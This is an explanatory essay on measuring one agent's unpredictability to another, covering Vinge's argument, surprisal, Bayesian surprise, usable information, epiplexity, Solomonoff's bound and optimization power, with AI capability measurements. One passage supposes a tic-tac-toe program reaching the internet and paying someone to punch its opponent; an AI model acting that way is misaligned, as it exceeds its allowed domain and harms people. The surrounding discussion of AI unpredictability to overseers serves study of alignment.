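# Measuring How Unpredictable One Agent Is to Another

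## What it means for one agent to be unpredictable to another

A person playing chess against a much stronger program can seldom predict the program's next move, but can predict before the game begins that the program will win. This is a little odd, because the program wins only through its moves.

Unpredictability in this sense is a relation between an acting agent, a predictor, and a domain. The predictor is the person or model that states what the agent will do, either as one guess or as a set of probabilities. The domain is the activity in which the agent acts, such as chess. A grandmaster's chess move may surprise a beginner but look routine to another grandmaster, and neither would be surprised by the grandmaster's moves at tic-tac-toe. A measure of how unpredictable a program is must therefore specify the predictor, the domain, and any aids the predictor has.

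Researchers can score how badly a predictor does by computing its surprise in bits, counting how often its guesses match the acting agent's actions, or estimating the acting agent's optimization power, which expresses how improbable that agent's results are. It is much less clear whether any of these scores rises with the capability gap, the difference in how well the predictor and the acting agent achieve a given goal. The idea that one of them should rise goes back to an argument about science fiction.

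### Vinge's argument

The novelist Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about a human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Authors have to work out what each character would do, and they can't do that for a character smarter than themselves.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, makes the same argument using Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A player who could predict Deep Blue's move in any position could make the same move, and so would play at least as well as Deep Blue. Anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue, including the engineers who built it, must therefore fail to predict at least some of its moves.

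The argument rules out only perfect prediction. A weaker player might still guess most of Deep Blue's moves, and the informal version doesn't specify how many the player must miss or how serious the misses must be. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* also restricts the claim to domains too complicated for perfect play and to predictors without machine aid. A reader's comment on that entry challenges the second condition by pointing out that, with enough paper, a person could carry out Deep Blue's whole calculation by hand and so predict each move exactly. That is true, but a person with the program's instructions and unlimited time could also play as well as Deep Blue, so the argument still holds. The objection does show that a description of the predictor should include its time and tools, since a club player with ten seconds is a different predictor from a club player with a copy of the program.

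The first condition matters for very small domains. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that even a perfect tic-tac-toe program can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies, because people can play tic-tac-toe perfectly too. The same entry warns that a domain can be larger than it appears. If the program could somehow reach the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent, its options would extend beyond the nine squares, and knowing perfect tic-tac-toe would no longer help to foresee them.

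The weaker agent can still predict some things. Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew that it would steer towards positions it rated as good for itself, and that it would usually win. *Vingean uncertainty* means being unsure of a smarter agent's actions while being confident of their outcome. Sometimes the weaker agent can also be confident about how the smarter agent will pursue that outcome. In an example from Arbital, people find a huge alien machine and cannot guess what it does. They can still recognise superconducting cables as an efficient way to carry power, and infer that able engineers built the machine for some purpose.

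### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

If someone is unsure of the moves in a game but sure of the result, a forecast of the moves cannot capture everything they believe about the game. A thought experiment in the same entry makes this point precise.

Suppose a club player is facing Deep Blue and, before each of the program's turns, writes down a probability for every legal move. These forecasts can be well calibrated and still give almost no information about which move the program will play. For example, a player who gives each of 20 legal moves a 5 percent chance is well calibrated, because moves rated at 5 percent are played 5 percent of the time.

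A second machine, RandomBlue, now takes Deep Blue's place. On each turn, the player again writes down a probability for each move Deep Blue might make in that position, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. RandomBlue is an *imitation agent*, meaning that it acts by drawing from the predictor's forecast of another agent. The player therefore has the same forecast of the next move for both machines in any given position, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

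Suppose the player cannot always tell a deep sacrifice from a blunder, and so assigns 5 percent of the probability on each turn to moves that throw the game away. Deep Blue never plays these moves, but RandomBlue plays one on 5 percent of its turns, so its chance of getting through 40 turns without one is 0.95 to the 40th power, or about 13 percent. A better predictor would assign less probability to the losing moves, and one who knew Deep Blue's every move would assign them none. RandomBlue would then play exactly as Deep Blue does, which is Vinge's argument again.

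The two machines also differ in what the player can learn from an unexpected move. Suppose the player gave 40 percent to move x and 1 percent to move z, and Deep Blue plays z. The 40 percent was the player's confidence that Deep Blue's search would rate x above every alternative. The search instead rated z highest. Move x may have been worse than it looked, but z also had to beat all the other moves. Since the player had almost dismissed z, the most likely explanation is that it is stronger than any move the player had found. The player should now expect the rest of the game to go worse than they expected before seeing z.

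When RandomBlue plays z, the player learns nothing of the kind, because RandomBlue picked z at random rather than through a search that ranked it above x. The player had rated z low, probably with reason, and so expects to win sooner.

Arbital attributes the difference to the player's lack of *logical omniscience*, the ability to see everything that follows from what one already believes. A player with unlimited computing power could follow each forecast through to the end of the game, and would have no separate opinion about the result. Real players cannot do this, so they hold beliefs about who will win that are separate from their probabilities for each move.

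This complicates measuring unpredictability. Given the same forecast, a score that depends only on the forecast and the move played gives z the same value whether Deep Blue or RandomBlue plays it, even though the move has improved Deep Blue's position and probably damaged RandomBlue's.

### Four ways a forecast can fail

A predictor can do badly for reasons unrelated to the acting agent's skill, as it does with RandomBlue. At least four things can make an action hard to predict.

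An agent can be unpredictable because it acts at random. In rock-paper-scissors, a child who picks each throw by rolling a die is as hard to predict as the best player in the world, and no amount of study helps the predictor. A chess player who chooses among the legal moves at random is also hard to predict, but loses to nearly everyone.

An agent can also be unpredictable because its style is unfamiliar. It may be no better than the predictor but have learned a different approach, or look for solutions in unusual places. Arbital notes that an AI program can be unpredictable to people while being less competent overall than they are, if it searches a part of a rich domain that people find hard to handle. The entry suggests that most anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour should be read this way. Unlike unpredictability due to randomness, this kind should decrease once the predictor has studied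 enough of the agent's past games, even if the predictor gets no better at chess.

An agent can also be unpredictable because it makes mistakes. A strong player who looks for the best move in a position will not always guess which blunder a weak player will make, so a less capable agent can still surprise a more capable one.

Vinge had in mind only the unpredictability that comes from superior ability, where the acting agent finds a better action than the predictor could have found. In the extreme case, the predictor could not recognise the action as good even after seeing it. Arbital's example is an 11th-century household that wants to cool its rooms. Its members would understand a scheme for running river water over nearby surfaces, but they would not understand a drawing of an air conditioner because they lack the physics that explains why it works.

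A weaker observer can easily confuse superior ability with error, since both produce moves that look wrong to that observer. In March 2016 AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played a five-game match against the champion Lee Sedol. After the second game, Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, drew attention to games that looked evenly balanced to human players but that AlphaGo went on to win. AlphaGo then lost the fourth game, and Yudkowsky added a note that the manner of the loss had at least partly invalidated his interpretation. To tell whether surprising moves reflect greater skill, an observer needs evidence of skill besides the moves' strangeness.

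### Measuring the capability gap separately

Chess has such evidence in the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. It rests on results alone. A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, and if player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, the formula for A's expected score per game is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

If A is rated 2400 and B is rated 2000, the exponent is −400/400, or −1, so A's expected score is 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. Ratings of 1400 and 1000 give the same expected score because only the difference matters. After each game, the rating system adjusts both ratings in proportion to the gap between the actual and expected scores, so a player who keeps doing better than expected will rise until their expected and actual scores match.

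The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate a rating lead from a score. *Chess and Informatics*, a set of lecture slides from the University at Buffalo, lists Deep Blue's win over Kasparov as 3.5 points to 2.5. That is 0.58 points per game, which corresponds to a rating lead of about 58 points. Six games are far too few to estimate the lead precisely, but even the most famous defeat of a human by a machine is weak evidence of a large capability gap.

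Outside games there is usually no opponent to beat, so researchers use success rates, the share of a fixed set of tasks that each agent completes. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, turns success rates into a *time horizon*. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff first estimate how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying experts to attempt it. They then run the AI agent six times on each task and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the agent a 50 percent chance of success. It measures the difficulty of the task, and the AI typically finishes such a task several times faster than the person did.

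*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon measure and estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 model. It found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and that the trend might have sped up since 2024. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), drew on tests of public models and found that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

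These horizons rank models well enough, but they are imprecise measurements. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its task set at the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, cited an estimate close to that limit, about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The human timings are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis and found that counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, although the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation.

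Even if time horizons were measured exactly, equal increases in them would not represent equal increases in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for an AI grows with the time it takes a human. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more generally that no scale of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, so scores can show that one model is better than another without showing how much better.

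The capability gap also depends on the domain. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google had measured on work inside the companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that when the research group Epoch AI gave six models some of its own staff's tasks, none met the standard it sets for employees. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's general capability index. A study that scores predictions on one kind of task and takes its capability gap from another may be comparing two unrelated quantities.

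### The test for a measure

If ability is measured separately, an experimenter can test whether a proposed measure of unpredictability rises with the capability gap, and only with the gap. The first part of the test requires only a ranking of agents by ability. The experimenter has one predictor forecast the play of agents with higher and higher ratings, and checks whether the measure rises. For the second part, the experimenter holds the gap fixed and changes something else, perhaps by adding random moves to one agent's play and offsetting the loss of strength elsewhere, or by letting the predictor study an unfamiliar opponent's old games. If the measure tracks only the gap, it should not change.

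Which agent is more skilled also matters. A grandmaster and a beginner will each fail to predict many of the other's moves. If a measure of unpredictability is high in both cases, it shows that the players differ, but we would still need their game results to learn which is better.

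## Theory: surprise in bits

The most direct way to score a forecast is to look up the probability it gave to the action that the agent then took. *Surprisal* converts that probability into bits. *Measuring surprisal in sound sequences*, a 2026 paper on the predictability of sounds, gives the standard definition. If the predictor gave an event probability p, the surprisal of the event is

S = −log₂ p.

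An event that the predictor thought certain has a surprisal of 0 bits, and each halving of the probability adds 1 bit. A move that the predictor gave a probability of 1 in 2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, a move at 1 in 4 has 2 bits, and a move at 1 in 1,024 has 10 bits.

The logarithm turns multiplication into addition, which makes it easy to score a whole game. A player who assigns probability 1/4 to one move and 1/8 to the next has assigned 1/32 to the pair, so the pair's surprisal is 2 + 3 = 5 bits. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), a paper on forecasting tournaments, points out that surprisal is the only score that gives the same total whether independent events are scored separately or together.

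*Cross-entropy* is the predictor's average surprisal over the agent's actions. If the agent takes action a with probability p(a), and the predictor's forecast for that action is q(a), the cross-entropy is

H(p, q) = −Σ p(a) log₂ q(a),

where the sum runs over all the actions open to the agent. An experimenter can estimate it without knowing p, by recording what the agent does and averaging the surprisals.

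### Why the score rewards honesty

Suppose a predictor believes that its opponent will castle with probability 0.7. One simple rule scores the predictor by the probability it gave to the outcome that occurs. An honest forecast then scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, but forecasting castling with probability 1 scores 0.7, so the predictor does better by exaggerating.

Surprisal removes that temptation. The honest forecast has an average surprisal of 0.88 bits, while a forecast of 0.9 averages 1.10 bits. A forecast of 1 has zero surprisal if the opponent castles and infinite surprisal if it doesn't.

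Statisticians call a score *proper* if a predictor can expect the best result by stating the probabilities it believes. Several scores are proper, including the Brier score, which squares the errors in the probabilities. Surprisal, also called the logarithmic score, is both proper and *local*: it depends only on the probability given to the action that occurred, not on how the predictor divided the rest among the other actions. According to *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018), it is the only score with both properties.

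If the predictor gives an action probability zero and the agent takes it, the average surprise stays infinite however good the later forecasts are. *Who has the best probabilities?* compares this to a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome and goes bankrupt. This is a problem in studies of people, who may round a small probability down to zero. Researchers can keep every probability above a small minimum, or use a bounded measure such as total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event.

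### Separating the agent's randomness from the predictor's error

A predictor facing a die-roller will have a high cross-entropy however good it is. To remove the part that no predictor could avoid, we can add and subtract the same term in the formula:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a) + Σ p(a) log₂ [p(a) / q(a)].

The agent's own *entropy*, H(p) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a), is the average surprisal of a predictor who knows the agent's exact probabilities. Cross-entropy equals this entropy plus the *excess surprise*, also called the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, D(p‖q).

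Excess surprise is never negative. The natural logarithm of any positive number x is at most x − 1, so Σ p(a) ln [q(a) / p(a)] is at most Σ p(a) [q(a) / p(a) − 1]. This simplifies to Σ q(a) − Σ p(a), which cannot exceed zero because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The first sum is the excess surprise with its sign reversed, apart from a constant factor. Excess surprise is zero only if the forecast matches the agent's probabilities exactly. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) uses this fact to show that the logarithmic score rewards honest forecasts.

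Suppose a predictor gives the four legal moves in a position, a, b, c and d, probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. If the agent is deterministic and always plays c here, the surprisal is −log₂ 0.15, or 2.74 bits, and all of it is excess because the agent has no randomness of its own. If the agent instead picks among the four moves with equal chances, and the predictor knows this and gives each move 0.25, the cross-entropy is 2 bits and none of it is excess. The table adds the two remaining combinations.

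| Agent | Forecast for a, b, c, d | Cross-entropy (bits) | Agent's entropy (bits) | Excess surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always plays c | 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10 | 2.74 | 0 | 2.74 |
| Picks at random | 0.25 each | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Always plays c | 0.25 each | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Picks at random | 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10 | 2.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |

Raw cross-entropy is between 2 and 2.74 bits in all four cases. With a uniform forecast, it is the same for both agents, although one of them would be perfectly predictable to someone who knew its habits.

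Excess surprise also determines how fast an informed gambler could win money by betting against the predictor. Suppose the predictor is a bookmaker who sets odds by its forecast and takes no margin. A winning bet on move c then pays 1/0.15, or 6.67 times the stake. A gambler who knows that the agent always plays c can multiply their money by 6.67, which is 2 to the power of 2.74. When the agent picks at random and the forecast is uniform, a winning bet pays four times the stake but wins only one time in four, so no gambler has an edge. Over a long run, a gambler who knows the agent's probabilities and bets optimally doubles their money about once for every bit of excess surprise.

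This partly resolves the puzzle about Deep Blue and RandomBlue. A player who gives each of 20 legal moves a 5 percent chance is surprised by log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits, at every move by either machine. RandomBlue draws its moves from the player's forecast, so p equals q and its excess surprise is zero. If Deep Blue always plays the same move in the same position, all 4.32 bits are excess.

The split doesn't show whether move c in the example was a brilliant sacrifice or a blunder. A beginner who always plays a losing move to which a grandmaster gave a probability of 0.15 also produces 2.74 bits of excess surprise. So the measure excludes the agent's randomness but doesn't distinguish between unfamiliar style, mistakes and superior skill.

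It is also harder to obtain than cross-entropy, because the experimenter must know p. With a program, the experimenter can often estimate p by starting from the same position many times and counting how often the program chooses each move. This is harder with a person, who remembers the position and, in recorded games, usually meets it only once.

### Bayesian surprise

Television static is a well-known problem for surprisal. Each frame is one of an enormous number of equally likely patterns, so every frame has very high surprisal, yet viewers lose interest within seconds. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* calls this the snow-screen paradox and credits the example to the vision researchers Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi.

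Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, proposed measuring how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs. The observer starts with a probability P(M) for each model M of how the world works. After seeing data D, the observer uses Bayes' theorem to calculate a new probability P(M|D). *Bayesian surprise* is the KL divergence between the new beliefs and the old:

Σ P(M|D) log₂ [P(M|D) / P(M)].

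Itti and Baldi named the unit a "wow". A model whose probability doubles scores one wow. The formula averages the scores of all the models, weighted by their new probabilities.

Suppose you are playing chess online against a stranger who you think is equally likely to be a master or a club player. They play a move that a master would choose 16 percent of the time and a club player 4 percent. You had given this move a 10 percent chance overall, so its surprisal is 3.32 bits. Your probability that the stranger is a master rises from 0.5 to 0.8, which is a Bayesian surprise of 0.28 bits. Later they play a very odd move that either kind of player would choose only 2 percent of the time. Its surprisal is higher, at 5.64 bits, but your opinion of the stranger doesn't change, so the Bayesian surprise is zero. *Novelty or Surprise?*, a 2013 paper on the psychology of the two ideas, uses a similar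 two-model case to show how far they can diverge.

Some authors reverse the roles of the old and new beliefs in the formula, so figures from different studies may not be comparable. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (2022) uses the reversed version, which would give 0.32 bits for the stranger's first move. If the world's rules stay fixed, this version equals the average surprisal of the observation under the separate hypotheses, weighted by their old probabilities, minus its overall surprisal. For the stranger's first move, that is 3.64 − 3.32 = 0.32. Noise scores low because the difference is zero when every hypothesis gives an observation the same probability, however improbable the observation was.

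The child who picks rock, paper or scissors by rolling a die will therefore give a predictor log₂ 3, or 1.58, bits of surprise on every throw, however long they play. But the Bayesian surprise fades once the predictor has concluded that the throws are random. Baldi and Itti (2010), in *Of bits and wows*, found that it falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples seen, so throw 100 should change the predictor's beliefs about a tenth as much as throw 10.

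The experimental support for the measure concerns attention. Itti and Baldi tracked the eyes of eight people watching clips from television, outdoor scenes and video games, and computed the Bayesian surprise of each part of the picture for a simple model of early vision. About 72 percent of gaze shifts went to places with more surprise than average. The figure was 84 percent where all four viewers of a clip looked at the same place. The measure predicted gaze nearly 20 percent better than the best alternative, which detected visual outliers. This is good evidence that people look towards things that would change their beliefs, but the participants were not trying to predict a more capable agent.

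### Yampolskiy's proposal

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy recasts Vinge's argument as a proof by contradiction about superintelligence, while allowing that predictions may still be better than chance. He proposes the same formal measure, Bayesian surprise, for the unpredictability that remains. As a heuristic, he suggests estimating the surprise as proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the agent.

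Bayesian surprise is a reasonable choice for excluding noise, and Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's remark that the unpredictability of intelligence is unlike randomness. But Yampolskiy does not derive or test the heuristic, or give units for intelligence. As Lewis argued, no scale of AI capability has equal units, so an experimenter could check whether surprise rises with the gap in intelligence, but not whether it is proportional to that gap.

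Even the weaker claim has a problem when the predictor learns. A club player might watch a thousand games by the same chess engine without getting any better at chess. The skill gap would stay the same, but each new game would change the player's beliefs less than the one before. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) describes this as a general limitation, in which an observer with a lot of data becomes "stubborn" and can overlook a rare but meaningful anomaly. One remedy it discusses compares the observer's present beliefs with those of a naive learner who has no strong opinions. This restores some sensitivity to anomalies after a long history, but the result then depends on how the experimenter defines the naive learner.

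Prior beliefs cause a similar problem from the start. A player who knows that the opponent is Deep Blue learns little about its ability from a strong move, while a player who thinks they are facing a novice learns a lot, even though the gap in ability is the same. A grandmaster who expects a strong opponent will revise that belief sharply if the opponent leaves a queen undefended.

The measured surprise also depends on which beliefs the experimenter tracks. The unexpected move z lowers the player's expectation of winning against Deep Blue but raises it against RandomBlue. A Bayesian measure applied to beliefs about the game's outcome would be positive in both cases, because KL divergence is never negative, so the figure alone would not show which machine had improved its position.

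### Predictors with limited computation

Itti and Baldi note that uncertainty can arise from randomness in the world, missing information, or limited computing resources. Excess surprise excludes randomness but combines the other two. The difference between those two matters for Deep Blue, because someone with its code lacks only the time to calculate its move.

Classical information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, doesn't represent this limitation. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the problem with encrypted messages intercepted from an enemy. In Shannon's theory, the messages contain a lot of information about the enemy's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are nearly worthless to an analyst who can't break the code.

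Xu and colleagues therefore begin with a set V of permitted prediction methods. V might contain all the neural networks of a certain size, or everything a club player could work out in ten seconds. If Y is the agent's move and X is the position, the *V-entropy* of Y given X is the lowest cross-entropy that any method in V can achieve when forecasting Y from X. If V contains every possible method, this equals Shannon's entropy. The *usable information* in X is how much seeing X lowers the V-entropy of Y.

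Under these definitions, computation can create information. Decrypting a message adds no information in Shannon's sense, but it greatly increases what an ordinary reader can use. Likewise, printing an engine's analysis beside a chess diagram doesn't help a predictor with unlimited computation, but it may reduce a club player's surprise by several bits per move.

V-entropy can be used to divide excess surprise into two parts. Suppose an agent's own entropy is 0.5 bits per move, the best club-level method for predicting it averages 2.2 bits of surprise per move, and a club player meeting it for the first time averages 3.0. The player's excess surprise is 2.5 bits. Of this, 0.8 bits come from unfamiliarity and could disappear with study. The other 1.7 bits would remain however many games the player studied, because no club-level method can remove them. The second part is closer to what Vinge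 meant, since it excludes surprise from a strange style that the predictor could learn.

Xu and colleagues also prove that enlarging V can never raise the V-entropy. So if a stronger predictor can use every method available to a weaker one, its best possible score against a given agent is at least as good. This is one of the few cases in which theory guarantees which way the score can move, but it covers only changes in the predictor. Among real players, a stronger one can't always use a weaker one's methods. A grandmaster may have forgotten how beginners think, and so predict a beginner's blunders less well than another beginner would.

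A later paper, *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), uses a version of usable information for single cases, and notes that it can be negative when the predictor would have done better to ignore the input. This can happen in chess. A predictor who knows only that there are 30 legal moves would give each one a probability of 1/30, so a queen sacrifice would have a surprise of 4.9 bits. Another predictor studies the board, decides that the sacrifice is a blunder, and gives it a probability of 1/500. If the agent plays it, the surprise for that predictor is 9.0 bits. The usable information from the position is then about −4 bits, because the predictor understood enough to reject the move but not enough to see why it works.

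### Epiplexity

V-entropy measures expected surprisal under the best method in V, but not how much the predictor would have to learn to find that method. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) account for this learning in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. Among programs that can produce a forecast within a time limit T, they choose the one with the smallest sum of its length in bits and its expected surprisal on the data. The length of that program is the data's *epiplexity*, and its expected surprisal is the data's *time-bounded entropy*.

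A string of fair coin flips has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program ("give each side probability one half") predicts it as well as possible. The repeating string 010101... is low in both. Photographs of animals have a lot of structure to learn, but shuffling their pixels removes the structure and leaves the entropy high. Finzi and colleagues also discuss AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules and the learning procedure are short, yet the trained network is large and plays better than any person. Under Shannon's theory, the program would seem to have learned almost nothing, since a fixed procedure can't add information.

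Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy distinguish two kinds of opponent that look equally unpredictable at first. Long study will improve predictions of an opponent whose play has high epiplexity. If the play has only high time-bounded entropy, the predictor has nothing to learn. To estimate which kind an opponent is, a researcher could train a neural network on the opponent's moves and plot its average surprisal as it learns. Finzi and colleagues use the area between this curve and its final level as a rough estimate of epiplexity. If the surprisal fell in a straight line from 4 bits to 2 bits per move over 10,000 moves and then stayed level, the estimate would be 10,000 bits. They also give a more rigorous method, which adds up the KL divergence between a trained network and a second network that learns from its output.

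Epiplexity depends heavily on what the predictor already knows. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the idea to markets and observes that a risk model can learn a great deal from a deterministic simulator of financial crises, because the model receives only the simulated prices and has to infer the pattern behind them. If the model receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity can collapse. Deep Blue's code would have the same effect for a predictor with enough time to run it.

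However, high epiplexity does not imply skill. A weak player with elaborate superstitions about where knights belong could give a predictor much more to learn than a strong player with a simple style.

### Solomonoff's bound

Ray Solomonoff, the founder of algorithmic information theory, proved that the total surprise an agent can cause a predictor with no limits on computation is finite. Hutter's *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* gives a short proof.

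The predictor keeps a list of hypotheses about the agent, each of which assigns a probability to every possible record of its actions. It gives each hypothesis a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and forecasts with the weighted average. Suppose the true hypothesis μ is on the list with weight w. For any record x, the average ξ(x) includes the term w × μ(x), and the other terms can't be negative, so

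ξ(x) ≥ w × μ(x), and therefore log₂ [μ(x) / ξ(x)] ≤ log₂ (1/w).

Surprisals add up over a record, so the expected value of the left-hand side is the total excess surprise over all the agent's actions. That total can't exceed log₂(1/w) bits, however long the record is.

Suppose the agent is one of 1,024 deterministic programs, and the predictor starts by giving them equal weight. The total excess surprise is then at most 10 bits. Each bit of surprise means that programs holding half of the remaining weight made the wrong prediction, so the predictor can discard them, and after ten halvings only the right program is left. Hutter shows that a predictor who always guesses the most probable action makes at most 2 ln(1/w) errors on a deterministic source, where w is the right program's starting weight. Here w is 1/1,024, so the predictor makes at most 13 errors.

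Solomonoff's own list contains every hypothesis that a computer program can express. The weight of each is roughly 2 to the power of −K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, known as its *Kolmogorov complexity*. The bound then becomes K bits. If a program of a million bits describes an agent completely, the agent can cause at most a million bits of excess surprise in its whole existence. Over 100 million actions that is an average of no more than 0.01 bits each. (For a chess program, the record includes the opponent's moves, so the description has to cover the opponent as well, unless the program is playing against itself.)

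An agent's surprises can come late. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a bound on future errors that depends mainly on how much more description is needed to specify the agent once the predictor has its past record. If that record is representative, little more is needed. But an agent that plays simply for a million moves and then switches to something complicated can still produce most of its surprise after the switch.

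The bound also implies that a more able agent isn't necessarily more surprising. Perfect chess has a short description: the rules and an instruction to search every line of play to the end of the game. No computer could ever finish that search, but a predictor with unlimited computing power could, so the best possible player would cause it very little total surprise. A club player with thousands of half-remembered openings and personal habits would need a much longer description, so the bound allows many more surprises from them.

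No real predictor can achieve this, because no computer can finish averaging over every program. Solomonoff called the method a "gold standard" for inductive systems. It gives the least surprise that any general method could achieve, and actual predictors may do far worse.

### A simple program that nobody can predict

An agent can make a series of left-or-right choices by using a secret seed of 256 random bits as an encryption key. It encrypts the number 1 and goes left if the first bit of the result is 0, or right if it is 1. It then does the same with 2, 3, 4 and so on. Finzi and colleagues note that JAX, a software library for numerical computing, generates random numbers in much the same way.

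If the encryption is good enough, this is a *pseudorandom generator*, a program that stretches a short seed into a long string that no feasible algorithm can distinguish from coin flips. An algorithm is feasible if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length. In 1982 the computer scientist Andrew Yao showed that this definition is equivalent to saying that no feasible algorithm, given the string so far, can guess the next bit noticeably better than chance.

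A predictor with unlimited computing power could try all 2²⁵⁶ seeds and discard those that don't match the agent's choices. Each choice eliminates about half of the remaining seeds, so after 256 choices or slightly more, only one would be left, and no later choice would surprise the predictor. A feasible predictor incurs about 1 bit of surprise per choice, or about a million bits over a million choices.

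Finzi and colleagues prove a precise version of this contrast. When a generator stretches a random k-bit seed into n bits, the Shannon entropy of the output is only k, because the seed determines the output. Yet for feasible observers, its time-bounded entropy is close to the maximum of n. Its epiplexity is close to a small constant, so a predictor would learn nothing useful even from years of studying the agent.

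All of this assumes that pseudorandom generators exist, which nobody has proved. They exist only if *one-way functions* do, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If P equals NP, every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Pseudorandom generators could not exist in that case, because it is quick to check whether a seed fits the agent's choices. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) described the question of whether P equals NP as still unsolved in late November 2026. Most cryptographers expect P and NP to differ, but proving this would not by itself establish that one-way functions exist.

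Unlike a stranger whose habits the predictor hasn't yet learned, the agent in this example stays unpredictable even when the predictor has all the information it needs. After a few hundred choices, the record almost certainly fits only one seed, but the predictor lacks the computing power to find it. The agent doesn't need more computing power than the predictor, so a cheap calculator with a secret seed could stay unpredictable to the largest data centre in the world.

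The agent could also play chess, using five bits from the generator to choose whenever there are 32 legal moves. Each such choice would give a feasible predictor 5 bits of surprise on average, practically all of it excess, and no amount of study would reduce it. A world-class engine would surprise a sensible predictor less, because many of its moves are obvious recaptures or the only way out of check. Although the agent with the generator would lose to nearly everyone, it would rank above the engine in lasting excess surprise.

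## Theory: optimization power in bits

Surprise in bits can rank a random chess player above a strong engine because it doesn't account for who won. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposed a score that depends only on the result. *Optimization power* is minus the base-2 logarithm of the share of possible outcomes that the agent wants at least as much as the one it achieved.

Suppose there are eight possible outcomes and the agent achieves the second best. Two of the eight, or 1/4, are at least that good, so the agent scores 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits, and the worst would score 0 because all eight outcomes are at least as good as the worst one.

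Counting outcomes this way treats them as equally likely, and they usually aren't. *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (Altair, 2023) gives the example of someone who flips three coins and wants as many heads as possible. Half of all attempts produce two or more heads, so two heads counts as 1 bit. One attempt in eight produces three heads, which counts as 3 bits.

MacDermott and Oldenziel (2023), in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, therefore build the definition on a *default distribution* p, the probabilities of the outcomes if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. The optimization power of an outcome x is then

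OP(x) = −log₂ Σ p(y),

where the sum runs over every outcome y that is at least as good as x. If an action can lead to several outcomes, its optimization power is the average of their scores, weighted by how likely the action makes them.

For example, suppose someone who picks legal moves at random would beat a certain weak chess player 5 percent of the time, draw 5 percent and lose 90 percent. With this default, a win scores −log₂ 0.05, or 4.32 bits. A draw scores −log₂ 0.10, or 3.32 bits, because the random player would win or draw 10 percent of the time. A loss scores 0. A program that wins 80 percent of its games against the same player, draws 15 percent and loses 5 percent has an optimization power of 0.80 × 4.32 + 0.15 × 3.32, or 3.96 bits.

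### Surprise at the result

Optimization power is the surprisal of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved, calculated as if no optimizer were present. This differs from the score of a move predictor, which depends on the surprisal of the moves themselves. It can also differ from the surprise of a real observer, who may know that an optimizer is present. A club player expects to lose to Deep Blue, so Deep Blue's win hardly surprises them, but it still scores many bits against a default of random moves.

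The calculation doesn't use the moves themselves, so a program that wins by obvious recaptures scores the same as one that wins by sacrifices nobody understood. The score therefore corresponds to the confident part of Vingean uncertainty, the belief about the outcome. Yudkowsky makes the related point that describing a system as having goals is useful when we can't predict its intermediate steps but can predict that it will end up in a narrow range of outcomes. If we already know that a coin always lands heads, saying that it wants to land heads adds nothing to that description.

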